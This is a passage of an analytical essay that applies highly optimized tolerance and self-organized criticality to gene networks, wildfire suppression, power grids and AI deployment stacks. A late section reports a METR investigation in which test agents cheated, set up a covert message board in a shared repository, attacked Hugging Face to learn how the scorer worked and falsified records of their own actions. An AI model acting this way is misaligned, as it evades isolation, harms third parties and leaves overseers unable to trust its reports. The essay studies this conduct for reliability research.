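Genes that control other genes also form bow-ties, according to Ghosh Roy, He and colleagues (2021), in *Bow-tie architecture of gene regulatory networks in species of varying complexity*. They define the core differently, as the largest group of genes in which each can influence every other, directly or through intermediates, and this core does not have to be narrow.

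| Species | Regulator genes | In the core | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 220 | 54 | 25% |
| Yeast | 159 | 83 | 52% |
| *Arabidopsis* (a plant) | 573 | 422 | 74% |
| Fruit fly | 149 | 86 | 58% |
| Mouse | 1,328 | 1,203 | 91% |
| Human | 1,456 | 1,187 | 82% |

The share of regulators in the core roughly increases with the number of cell types in the species. The core is smaller in *E. coli* and yeast, and larger in the other four species, than in random networks in which every gene has the same number of connections. Ghosh Roy and colleagues suggest that a larger core gives signals more alternative paths, which makes the network more robust to most disturbances but more fragile to those aimed at the core. They did not test this hypothesis.

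The trend is uncertain because the data come from five databases with different standards of evidence. The networks for mice and humans include predicted interactions as well as observed ones. Randomly adding or removing 10% of the connections did not eliminate the trend, but this test does not account for systematic differences between the databases.

A core of 1,187 interlinked genes is also very different from a single protocol. If one gene fails, signals may be able to bypass it, whereas network applications cannot bypass IP. The same label therefore covers structures that probably differ greatly in fragility, which weakens the claim that all robust complex systems share one architecture.

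### Does a core have to be fragile?

A narrow core might not be fragile at all if it is simple, well tested or duplicated. Each of these helps against some failures.

A simple core has fewer parts that can contain faults, and it can have more independent versions. *Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022) describes the Hourglass Theorem, under which a stronger shared layer, roughly one that guarantees more, supports more applications, but fewer underlying systems can provide it. A weak layer like IP can run on almost anything, so a fault in one kind of equipment need not affect the rest. The theorem also explains why cores do not always stay simple, since application developers benefit from a stronger layer. The Internet engineer Steve Deering warned in 2001 that proposals to add functions to IPv4 were widening the hourglass's waist.

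Constant use exposes ordinary faults in a core quickly, and metabolism has been in use for billions of years. But this tests a core only under conditions that have already occurred, so a core that is reliable in daily use may still fail under new conditions or a deliberate attack.

Duplication protects against independent faults, as with the three routers, but not against a fault that all the copies share. Copies that work differently are safer, though they take more work to maintain. Whitacre adds that new components can bring vulnerabilities of their own. Akhshabi and Dovrolis recommend a wider waist, with several general protocols that provide largely different services. They propose this to make the network easier to change, but it would also limit how much depends on any one protocol.

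Cells also defend themselves by regulating the core closely. Tanaka and colleagues point out that ATP levels seldom change much, so the architecture that creates the danger also helps to contain it. Chandra and colleagues show that in glycolysis, this control requires the cell to make more enzyme or risk oscillations.

None of these measures stops hijacking, because a simple, well-tested core with many copies is as useful to a virus as to the cell. Protection requires something that checks what is using the core, such as an immune system or a firewall.

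The objection therefore holds for how often a core fails, but not for how much is lost when it does. Suppose that 200 services each have their own equipment, which is out of order 1% of the time, independently. On average two services are out, and more than ten are out at once less than 0.001% of the time. Now suppose that all 200 depend on one core that is out only 0.01% of the time, and that nothing else fails. The average falls a hundredfold, to 0.02 services, but all 200 are now out together 0.01% of the time, which is more often than more than ten were out at once before.

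### Sharing and the PLR model

The PLR model cannot represent this trade-off because it treats events as independent. In the model, the largest losses occur where protection is thinnest, but in a bow-tie the largest loss can come from the best-protected part. The designer may already know about this danger, just as biologists know that cells die without ATP. Sharing a part can still be better if separate parts would require too many resources or fail more often.

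Large fires in well-protected parts of a managed forest would count against HOT. In a system with a shared core, however, a large failure in a well-protected part is compatible with optimization, so a test for HOT must first establish which parts of the system depend on which others.

Sharing alone does not produce a power law. In the example of the 200 services, the core causes losses of only one size. A wide range of sizes requires parts with very different numbers of dependents, as in metabolism, where a few carriers serve many reactions and most substances serve two or three. If all parts failed equally often and each failure stopped only the functions that directly use the part, the distribution of losses would match the distribution of dependents. Real failures don't always meet these conditions, as the carriers and precursors show. Engineers can measure the losses by switching off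 one shared part at a time in a test copy of the system and counting the functions that stop. To test for hijacking, they would also need to feed the core harmful inputs in the correct format.

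## Whether suppressing small failures makes large ones more likely

Critics of fire suppression often argue that putting out small fires leads to enormous ones later, and researchers have given the same warning about small blackouts. At least three mechanisms could produce this pattern:

- Build-up. Small events release stress, such as fuel in a forest or load on a grid. If someone prevents them, the stress stays and feeds a larger event later. This is the SOC version of the claim.
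- A shifted budget. Money spent on common events is no longer available for rare ones, so the rare ones do more damage. This is the HOT version.
- Selection. Suppression eliminates most small events and hardly affects the large ones. Large events then make up a greater share of the total without becoming more frequent.

The right remedy depends on the cause. If stress is building up, managers should release it deliberately. If resources for protection are in the wrong place, managers should move them or add more. But if large fires make up a greater share only because suppression has reduced the number of small ones, ending suppression would add small fires without preventing any large ones.

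### Stress with only one way out

In the self-organized forest, as many trees burn in the long run as grow. Putting out nine in ten fires as they ignite has the same effect as making lightning ten times rarer. The density of the forest hardly changes, so about as many trees burn each year as before. But they burn in a tenth as many fires, which are ten times as large on average.

In *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize*, Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013) tested both avoiding and provoking cascades in a sandpile model. The model is a network of a million nodes, each linked to three others. A node can hold two grains. A third grain makes it topple and send one grain to each neighbour, and every grain that moves has a 5% chance of disappearing. The controller decides how often a new grain lands on a full node and so starts a cascade, but cannot remove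 sand.

Each step adds one grain, and each toppling loses 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 grains on average. The pile therefore stays in balance only if it averages about 6.7 topplings per added grain, whatever the controller does. The average cascade has 6.7 topplings if 99% of grains start one, but 133 if only 5% do.

In the simulations, provoking cascades so that 99% of grains started one gave the distribution of cascade sizes a lighter tail than leaving the pile alone, and limiting cascades to 5% of grains gave it a heavier tail. Noël and colleagues approximate the distribution by a power law with an exponential cutoff, which is about 90 topplings when 99% of grains start a cascade and about 38,000 when 5% do. Under this approximation, fewer than one grain in 10 million starts a cascade of at least 1,000 topplings in the first case, and about one in 1,100 does in the second. Avoiding small cascades therefore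 makes large ones more frequent in absolute terms. It also moves a pile that would normally stay below its critical point closer to that point.

Avoiding cascades can still be the better policy. If damage is proportional to the number of topplings, average damage is the same under every policy, so avoidance brings long quiet periods without raising average damage. If damage grows faster than cascade size, the best policy avoids some cascades and allows others. In one example, where each quiet step brings a fixed benefit and the damage from a cascade grows as its size to the power 1.3, the controller does best by letting about 24% of grains start a cascade.

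The OPA model of power grids has a similar balance, because its engineers strengthen lines only after they fail. *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* (Newman, Carreras and colleagues, 2011) used a simulation of this kind to compare ways of preventing blackouts. Some measures made blackouts of all sizes rarer but left the ratio of large to small ones unchanged. Others made small blackouts rarer but large ones more frequent. In one measure of the second type, operators could relieve a few overloaded lines but not many, so lines failed only once the number of overloads passed a threshold.

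The earlier rough calculation for a grid of 1,000 lines shows how this can happen. To keep up with demand, about 208 lines had to fail and be upgraded each year, in 20 cascades of about ten lines each. If operators prevent half of the initial failures, the load on the grid rises until the remaining ten cascades average about 21 lines each. The branching ratio rises from 0.90 to 0.95, and the cutoff beyond which cascades become very rare roughly quadruples. But if planners also build half of the new capacity in advance, the ratio stays at 0.90 and the number of cascades halves. In this model, preventing small blackouts makes large ones more likely only if nobody otherwise makes the upgrades that the small ones would have prompted.

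### Brush fires on both sides of a border

The best-known field evidence for build-up comes from a comparison of southern California, where firefighters had fought brush fires for decades, with northern Baja California in Mexico, where they intervened much less. The geographer Richard Minnich mapped fires in both regions from satellite images taken between 1972 and 1980. According to the California Fire Science Consortium's summary of the study, *Fire Mosaics in Southern California and Baja California* (2011), about 8% of the shrubland burned on each side of the border, but Mexico had twice as many fires, so its average fire was smaller. Minnich concluded in 1983 that past fire management was the only significant difference that could explain the contrast.

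The summary also reports a difference in season. North of the border, fires after 1 September, when the Santa Ana winds blow, accounted for two-thirds of the area burned, but only about a fifth of the fires in Baja California occurred in autumn.

Keeley, Fotheringham and Morais (1999), in *Reexamining Fire Suppression Impacts on Brushland Fire Regimes*, add that the 1983 study did not demonstrate a statistical difference between the regions, and that its map included two huge Californian fires from outside the study period. They examined records from nine Californian counties going back to at least 1910. If suppression had caused large fires, average fire size should have increased over the century, but it did not increase significantly in any county, and in four it fell. Los Angeles County recorded 357 fires up to 1950, averaging 827 hectares, and 1,392 after that, averaging 360. Very large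 fires were not new there, since one burned more than 24,000 hectares in 1878.

Part of the decline in average fire size could reflect poor early records, because agencies may have left out small fires. When Keeley and colleagues excluded fires below 100 hectares, a slight downward trend remained. Among fires above 1,000 hectares, there was no trend. The largest tenth of fires accounted for 75% of the burned area up to 1950 and 79% afterwards.

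This is good evidence that suppression did not enlarge fires in Californian brushland, but we can learn little from it about what happens when suppression does keep fire out. Fuel can build up only if less land burns, and the burned area did not fall significantly in any of the nine counties. A growing population started more fires, and firefighters seem to have mostly offset the increase.

Extra fuel might not have mattered much. In the Santa Monica Mountains, 38% of the brush that burned in fires above 5,000 hectares was only 11 to 20 years old. In autumn winds of more than 100 km/h, fire crosses both young and old brush, so a patchwork of recent burns does not reliably stop it.

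Keeley and Fotheringham (2001), in *Historic fire regime in southern California shrublands*, called the differences between southern California and Baja California inconclusive. Minnich and Franco-Vizcaíno (2009), in *A probabilistic view of chaparral and forest fire regimes in southern California*, still advised the Mexican authorities to preserve Baja California's fine-grained mosaic of vegetation because it resists extensive fires. The dispute is hard to settle by comparing the two regions because they differ in wind as well as fire policy.

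The fuel build-up argument is more promising for conifer forests. Keeley and colleagues accept that in much of the western United States, firefighters almost eliminated the frequent fires that used to thin these forests, and that hazardous amounts of fuel accumulated. In California's conifer forests, ground that recently burned at low intensity is much less likely to burn at high intensity in the next few years. *Fire deficit increases wildfire risk for many communities* makes a similar case for towns in Canada's boreal forest, where agencies station crews near people and put out many fires while they are small.

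The evidence on whether suppression makes severe fires more likely is mixed. *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem, a Solution* (2026) found no relation between the years since a grove last burned and the share of it that burned severely, and attributes fire behaviour mainly to weather and climate. A 2025 review, *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity*, says that long-term monitoring of the effects of suppression is rare and the results are undetermined. Suppression seems likely to let fuel build up in conifer forests, but how much this contributes to the largest fires is uncertain.

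### Moving a fixed budget

HOT implies a different danger, which arises even if no fuel accumulates. In the earlier PLR example with three kinds of fire, the best plan gave the common fire 0.593 of the budget. Suppose the forester raises this to 0.70, perhaps because residents complain about frequent fires, and cuts the other two shares in proportion, from 0.275 and 0.132 to 0.203 and 0.097.

| | Best plan | More for the common fire | Best plan with 10% more money |
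|---|---|---|---|
| Common fire (probability 0.9) | 1.85 | 1.04 | 1.35 |
| Occasional fire (0.09) | 12.2 | 23.4 | 9.9 |
| Rare fire (0.01) | 56 | 104 | 46 |
| Expected loss | 3.3 | 4.1 | 2.6 |

The new plan cuts the loss from the common fire by almost half and nearly doubles the losses from the other two kinds. The chance that a fire causes a loss of 20 or more rises from 1% to 10% because the occasional fire now causes a loss above 20, although no kind of fire has become more likely. Nine fires in ten do less damage than before, so people may praise the forester for some time before they notice the mistake.

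A larger total budget can reduce every loss. The forester could also pay for the extra protection with new money and leave the other two shares unchanged. That would take about 11% more budget and give an expected loss of 2.6, with the loss from the rare fire still at 56. Suppressing common fires does harm in this model only when it takes protection away from something else.

Even then, a larger worst case does not prove that the forester made a mistake. Moving from an equal split of the original budget to the best plan raises the rare loss from 8 to 56 but reduces the expected loss from 8 to 3.3. The shift to 0.70 raises the expected loss because it starts from a plan that already balances the three kinds of fire. A forester who had neglected common fires would be right to spend more on them, unless very large losses were especially harmful.

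Budget records from managed forests could show whether agencies make this mistake. Researchers would look for places where agencies stopped thinning vegetation because they moved the money elsewhere, and check whether fires there grew larger soon afterwards. The evidence from California and Baja California cannot answer this, because it does not include how each region divided its spending. The model also assumes that protection against one kind of fire is useless against the others. A crew hired for small fires may put out some that would have grown, in which case spending more on common fires would also reduce losses from rare ones.

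### Fewer small fires, the same large ones

Suppose that 100 fires start in a year. Without suppression, 99 of them would burn 10 hectares each and one, on the windiest day, would burn 1,000, about half of the total. If firefighters hold each of the 99 to one hectare but cannot stop the last one, the total falls from 1,990 hectares to 1,099. The largest fire's share rises to 91%, although it still burns 1,000 hectares. If the agency records only fires above 5 hectares, the average recorded fire also rises from about 20 hectares to 1,000.

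Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, call this effect the suppression bias. To separate it from the build-up of fuel, they simulated fires that did not affect one another. They gave each ignition its own date and weather and ran it under five policies: no suppression, three strengths of ordinary suppression, and a "progressive" policy that suppresses intense fires more heavily than mild ones. Ordinary suppression works best against mild fires and is almost useless against the most intense. The researchers ran 5 million fires across a range of dryness and another 5 million across a range of fuel loads.

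Under the strongest ordinary suppression, the largest 1% of simulated fires burned 91% of the total area, compared with 4% without suppression. The real American figure is 98%. The 4% is probably too low for a real forest, because the simulated fuel was continuous, with no roads, rivers or old burns to stop fires from spreading for as long as the weather allowed. Unsuppressed fires would therefore differ less in size than real ones do.

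Suppression reduced the total burned area. It also did not make large fires more frequent, because suppression in the simulation can only shorten the distance a fire advances each day, so no fire could grow larger than it would have without suppression. The Northern Rockies Fire Science Network's *Fire suppression biases fires to be more extreme* (2026), a brief on this work, is therefore right about the average fire, but its title is easy to misread as a claim that suppression creates extreme fires.

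The change in the mix still matters because plants that survive mild fires but not severe ones lose the kind of fire they can tolerate. Under the strongest suppression, the share of a fire that burned at high severity more than doubled on average. Average severity rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 3, as much as it rose from 102 years of simulated climate change. The burned area also grew faster as the climate dried, doubling every 14 years instead of every 39, although it started from a much lower level. An agency that looked only at this trend could conclude that suppression was increasing the burned area, even while suppression kept it below what it would otherwise have been.

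The progressive policy, which lets mild fires spread and attacks intense ones, reduced the severely burned share by about 15% compared with no suppression. Kreider and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may not always be safe or possible, particularly near houses.

Field data support the assumption that suppression fails mainly in extreme conditions. *Fire lines adjacent to aspen are unlikely to hold* (2026) studied fires in the southern Rocky Mountains between 2019 and 2023. Extreme conditions largely predicted whether a fire line would hold, and fire growth was the most important predictor. Across all the fires, vegetation type explained little or nothing about whether a line held.

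Selection alone cannot explain recent changes in wildfires in the American West. *Study finds fewer — but more destructive — fires in the West* (Dix, 2026) reports a comparison of 1992–2006 with 2007–2020. The number of fires per year fell by 31%, but the burned area rose by 40%, and fires above 125,000 acres (about 500 km²) increased by 136%. Selection alone would have raised the share of very large fires but not their number. Accumulated fuel and a hotter, drier climate could each have made them more common. The figures cannot separate these two causes, so they are not by themselves evidence that suppression backfired.

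### When prevention simply helps

Suppressing small events makes large ones more frequent through build-up when stress keeps growing, small events release most of it, and the unreleased stress makes later events larger or harder to stop. Conifer forests that used to burn often probably meet these conditions. Californian brushland did not, because as much of it burned under fire suppression as before, and wind mattered more than the age of the fuel. For power grids, the answer depends mainly on whether companies strengthen lines before the lines fail.

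Many failures release no stress. If a power plant disconnects because someone set a relay wrongly, the grid is no safer afterwards, and correcting the setting prevents both small and large blackouts. Small failures can also be useful because they reveal weak points, but operators can find those without a blackout by investigating and upgrading a line that nearly failed as though it had failed.

Where stress does build up, managers can remove it instead of only preventing its release. This works even in the sandpile. Suppose nine full cells form a square with no full cells around it. A grain that lands on one of the nine causes 9.1 topplings on average. Emptying the centre cell first reduces the average to 8.0, emptying a corner reduces it to 7.2, and emptying the middle of a side reduces it to 7.1. The centre is the worst choice because a grain landing on any of the other eight still topples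 all nine cells. De Jongh, Boucherie and van Lieshout (2026) prove in *Optimal local interventions in the two-dimensional Abelian sandpile model* that, for square blocks in general, the best places to remove sand balance shrinking the largest avalanches with reducing as many avalanches as possible.

Controlled burning does the same for a forest. *Exploring Fire Management Strategies at the Wildland-Urban Interface* (2026) simulated a stylized landscape over 31 years. Each patch burned an average of 1.88 times without management, 1.41 times with suppression, and 0.72 times with both suppression and controlled burning. These figures measure how often land burned, not how large the fires were, but they suggest that combining the two methods works better than suppression alone.

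Suppression can also be strong enough to stop large fires as well as small ones. In a simulated Mediterranean landscape, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* found that the most active suppression reduced the burned area by up to about 89%. Large fires' share of that area also fell, from more than 80% without suppression, so the area they burned must have shrunk proportionally more than the area burned by small fires. This policy depends on sustained firefighting, because the unburned fuel will still be there if the effort stops.

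To find out which mechanism is at work, managers should count large events per year instead of measuring their share of the total. If the share rises but the yearly number stays the same, the likely cause is selection, and prevention is doing no harm. If the yearly number rises, timing and location can help distinguish build-up from a shifted budget. Build-up should take years and follow the growth of fuel or load, whereas the effect of a shifted budget should appear as soon as protection is gone, in the places that lost it.

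## Whether optimized AI deployment stacks would show the same profile

An AI deployment stack includes the model, the hardware and software that run it, filters on its inputs and outputs, tools such as web search, and the agent software that lets the model act over many steps. Operators tune all of these to reduce failures, with limited money and time, so HOT is a natural candidate for explaining how these stacks fail.

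| In the PLR model | In an AI service |
|---|---|
| Kinds of event | Hardware and software faults, unusual inputs, attacks |
| Protection | Testing, spare capacity, filters, human review |
| Loss | Failed tasks, downtime, harm to users or others |
| Spark distribution | How often each kind of event occurs in use |

If the mapping holds, common problems should each do little damage, rare ones should each do much more, and a change in how people use the service should also be damaging.

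### Which assumptions fit

Highly optimized tolerance assumes a limited budget, and AI deployment fits that assumption well. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analysed 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs language models. When a machine failed, the shortage of spare graphics processors limited how well the service could recover.

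Operators also tune protection to the failures they measure. Long requests to the Microsoft service used to time out, so engineers changed how it keeps connections open. One customer's timeout rate then fell from 2.72% to 0.47% within a month. Monitoring was weaker on endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach a model) with little traffic, where HOT predicts thin protection. But only about one of the 156 incidents fell into that category.

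Operators can only tune a system against failures they notice. According to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), companies that host openly available models sometimes return a success code with an error message. An operator who counts only error codes would miss these failures.

HOT's assumption of stable probabilities fits AI deployment badly. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, and that new uses and vulnerabilities appear at a similar pace. They expect models based on past losses to lag behind. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the network-testing company Ookla counted the days on which user complaints about a service exceeded ten times their median. Across four AI apps, it found six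 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later, 39 of them for Anthropic's Claude. User growth could explain part of the increase. A higher total also would not change the best division of a budget in the PLR model, which depends only on the mix of events. The changing uses that Trout and colleagues describe are therefore the more serious problem for HOT.

The model also assumes that events are independent, which the records of outages and agent failures contradict.

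### An attacker who looks for the weakest point

In the forest models, where sparks land doesn't depend on where the firebreaks are, but an attacker can study the defences first. In the PLR example with three kinds of fire, the plan with the lowest expected loss allowed losses of 1.85, 12.2 and 56.2. An attacker who can choose the kind of event will always choose the one that causes the loss of 56.2.

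The defender can reduce this worst loss by moving protection to the kind of event that causes it, repeating this until all the losses are equal. Each kind then gets a third of the budget, and every event causes a loss of 8. This removes the heavy tail, but if no attacker comes, the average loss is 8 instead of 3.3.

Most services face both accidents and attacks. If one event in ten comes from an attacker, the original plan loses 8.6 per event on average and the equal split loses 8. Giving half the budget to the common kind of event and a quarter to each of the others reduces the average loss to 5.3, and the largest loss from any event is 15. If attacks make up less than about 9% of events, the original plan does better than the equal split.

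Equal protection works poorly when there are many kinds of attack. If the same budget is split equally among n kinds, each event causes a loss of n² − 1, which is 99 for ten kinds and 9,999 for a hundred. These figures use the forest's value of b = 2. The value for an AI service is unknown, but the loss rises with n for any positive b. Attackers can try very many methods on a service that accepts any text, including some that the defender has not thought of. Defenders therefore need some protection that works against many kinds at once, such as a limit on how much money an agent can spend.

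### How long outages last

Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected incident reports up to August 2024 for eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI. The median incident lasted about an hour, and each service averaged between two and four hours per incident. The table compares the longer incidents with an exponential distribution that has a median of one hour.

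| | Over 3 hours | Over 10 hours | Over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 26% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Character.AI | 31% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Exponential | 12.5% | 0.1% | 1 in 17 million |

Long incidents are far more common than under an exponential distribution, but the figures do not look like a power law either. With a tail exponent of 1, fewer than half of the incidents that last 10 hours would last 24, whereas here most do. If Anthropic's average of 2.7 hours covers the same incidents, those longer than a day averaged at most 35 hours, so the tail must also end soon after a day. A mix of short faults and a separate group of problems that took about a day to close would fit better than a power law.

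More recent data could settle this. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) presents a public archive of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and related services between January 2025 and October 2026. Its analysis focuses on 709 disruptions that lasted between one and 24 hours, with an average of 3.6 hours. This excludes the longest disruptions, so a study of the tail would need the full archive.

Duration is also a poor measure of loss. Wu examined how AI service outages affected developers who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour outage, about a third fewer of these developers than usual released a new program. Programs already in use kept trading normally because they did not need the service while running.

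The Microsoft incidents seem well contained, since 96% affected a single endpoint. However, the sample has no incidents from Microsoft's two most critical severity levels, so this figure may not apply to the largest failures. Ranganathan and colleagues also report only the median and 75th percentile of the time to mitigate an incident, because they consider these more useful in daily operations than extreme values. That is sensible for running a service, but the question here depends on the extreme values.

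### Failures that services share

Outages at one provider often affect several of its services. Chu and colleagues found that 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of the services they studied. At OpenAI, 8% affected all four and 58% affected only one, so a provider can do a lot to keep failures separate.

Chu and colleagues' data do not establish that AI providers fail independently. They observed no correlation between providers and suggest using one as a backup for another, but ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude did (24%), compared with 11% of all days. Seven days are too few to rule out chance, and both services fail more often on weekdays, which could explain some of the overlap.

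Providers can also depend on the same suppliers. *Mass Criticality*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, describes how a faulty configuration file at the internet company Cloudflare made ChatGPT, X and Spotify unavailable on 18 November 2025. Trout and colleagues add that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. As with other shared cores, the largest loss could come from a part that is well protected and seldom fails.

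### No fitted distribution of losses

No published study appears to have fitted a distribution to losses from AI incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses, covers about 1,500 incidents and rates their severity for ten types of harm. These ratings can rank incidents but cannot give a tail exponent, because a rating of 4 need not mean twice the harm of a 2. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) assumes a power law for damage in its simulation. Trout and colleagues see signs of a thickening tail in the move from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. These examples suggest that the worst incidents have become more serious, but AI use grew enormously in the same years, and more incidents would produce a worse maximum even if the distribution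 had not changed.

The closest example with a fitted tail comes from computer security. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal identities lost per event. They explain it by the sizes of organizations. The largest possible loss grows as an organization's size to the power 1.3, so if sizes have a tail exponent of about 1, the exponent for losses should be about 1/1.3, or 0.77. A market with a few huge AI providers and many small ones could likewise produce a heavy tail in AI losses, without any cascade or optimization.

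### High scores and inconsistent answers

A model can also fail while the service around it works normally. Trout and colleagues report that AI agents are gaining capability faster than reliability, which includes consistency. For example, a model might answer 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try, but answer all five close variants correctly for only 86% of them.

This would look like HOT's combination of good average performance and sensitivity to small changes, but random errors could produce the same drop. A model that gets each variant right with probability 0.97, independently, gets all five variants right 86% of the time. HOT more specifically predicts that a model should fail repeatedly on the same variants, and that these should be of a kind that was rare in its training and testing.

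Even repeated failures on one kind of question, such as questions about images, might only mean that the model is bad at interpreting images. That would be a general weakness, not a tradeoff for doing well elsewhere. An error rate also does not measure how much harm the errors would cause.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much clearer failure of independence. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skills, each in its own closed environment. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. All the agents could install software from a shared repository, where they noticed traces of one another. One agent set up a message board by creating folders in the repository's cache.

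More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 within five days. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. If 1,200 independent agents each had a 5% chance of joining such an attack, about 60 would join, and more than 100 almost never would. METR also found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, so testing agents individually would have underestimated the danger even if the measurements were accurate.

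The repository acted as a shared core, and the agents hijacked it much as a virus uses a cell's machinery. METR notes that the repository's makers did not explicitly design it to keep users apart. HOT predicts such a gap where nobody anticipated trouble, but an ordinary oversight in a poorly optimized system would look the same. The agents also searched the test for its weakest point, as the attacker does in the PLR example.

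SOC explains the incident less well. No stress had built up slowly beforehand for the attack to release, and activity declined after many of the agents' runs ended.

The incident also shows a difficulty in tuning protection to past failures. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. METR had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, because the transcripts were so long.

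### When shared tools would produce cascades

Agents that share a tool could produce cascades without communicating. Suppose that each failed call makes an agent send three more, and each of these fails with probability f. The branching ratio is 3f. At a failure rate of 10%, one failure leads to an average of 1.4 failures in total, including itself. At 30% the average is 10, and at one in three it is infinite. The extra calls also increase the load on the tool, which can raise f.

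For SOC, something must also bring the system back to this point repeatedly. Operators would have to let demand use up spare capacity in quiet periods and add capacity mainly after overloads, like the engineers in the OPA model of power grids. The Microsoft service shows some of this behaviour. Its text output grew by 27% between April and June 2025, and staff resolved 15 of the 156 incidents by adding capacity by hand. But operators weaken this feedback when they forecast demand and add capacity early. They can also limit retries or refuse new requests when a queue is full, as Microsoft's engineers did, which keeps the branching ratio down however heavy the load.

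If many customers send their own agents to the same tool, the forest with many owners is a better comparison. Each customer gains by retrying quickly, but the resulting delays mostly affect others. Selfish use could therefore push the tool well past its critical point rather than letting it settle there. Charging for each call might help, although Vorobeychik and colleagues had mixed results when they tested fines for planting trees in their model. A single operator who controls all the agents can set a common limit on retries, which brings the system closer to HOT.

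### Software is easier to repair than a forest

A forest takes decades to regrow, while an operator can patch software, return to an earlier version, or switch users to another copy. Quick repair greatly reduces the losses from wrong expectations. In the PLR example, swapping the probabilities of the common and rare fires adds about 48 to the average loss per event. An operator who notices after five events and moves the protection loses about 240 extra in total, compared with about 4,800 for one who takes a hundred events to notice.

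Repair is often slower than this suggests, because finding the cause takes time. In a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024 that Chu and colleagues reconstruct, staff took 2 hours and 43 minutes to identify the problem and 10 minutes to apply a fix. At Microsoft, 28% of the incidents needed an urgent change to code or configuration, which took longer than other remedies because engineers had to validate it. The slowest quarter of incidents took more than 32 hours to mitigate in April and more than 49 hours in May.

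Fast updates can also cause large failures. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare rushed out a defence against a flaw in React, a widely used web toolkit, and triggered a hidden bug that affected 28% of its traffic. In Wu's archive, changes to software or configuration account for 20% of the AI disruptions with a stated cause. That share is uncertain because 95% of status reports give no cause.

Diverse copies help only against faults they do not share. RUSI notes that when an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, Linux systems kept running. Running the same model with two hosting companies gives some of this protection, since *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* found that slow responses depend on the combination of model and host. But both copies have the same weights, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. Notebookcheck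 (2026) recommends a smaller model on the user's own hardware as a fallback, which gives up some quality for more independence.

Software is easy to repair, which is a good reason to expect shorter outages than HOT would suggest. This argument is weaker when agents act in the world, because restoring an earlier version of the software does not recover leaked data or undo an attack on another company.

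### Measurements that would decide

Several measurements could show whether HOT, SOC or neither describes these services:

- **Losses in a common unit.** Researchers could add the number of users or failed tasks to the durations in Wu's archive. They could then test whether the tail follows a power law, though Clauset and colleagues' experiments suggest that this may take about 1,000 losses.
- **Frequency, protection and loss for each kind of event.** With b = 2, HOT predicts that an event ten times rarer than another does about 4.6 times the damage. Operators would also have to show that the rare event received less testing or review, since some rare events are more harmful for other reasons.
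- **Further failures per failure.** Logs of retries and timeouts would give the branching ratio at different loads. SOC predicts that it returns to nearly one after operators add capacity and demand grows again.
- **Joint failures.** If two providers are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both should be down 0.01% of the time. Groups of agents need a similar comparison, with and without access to shared tools.

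The most direct test of the fragility HOT predicts would be to compare a tuned stack with a copy saved before the tuning, which nobody could do with a real forest. An operator could give both versions the same two sets of tasks in a closed test environment. One set would match normal use, and the other would contain the same kinds of task with the common and rare ones swapped. If HOT is right, the tuned version should do better than the earlier copy on the normal set and worse on the swapped one. If it does better on both, the tuning improved the service without making it more fragile to that change.
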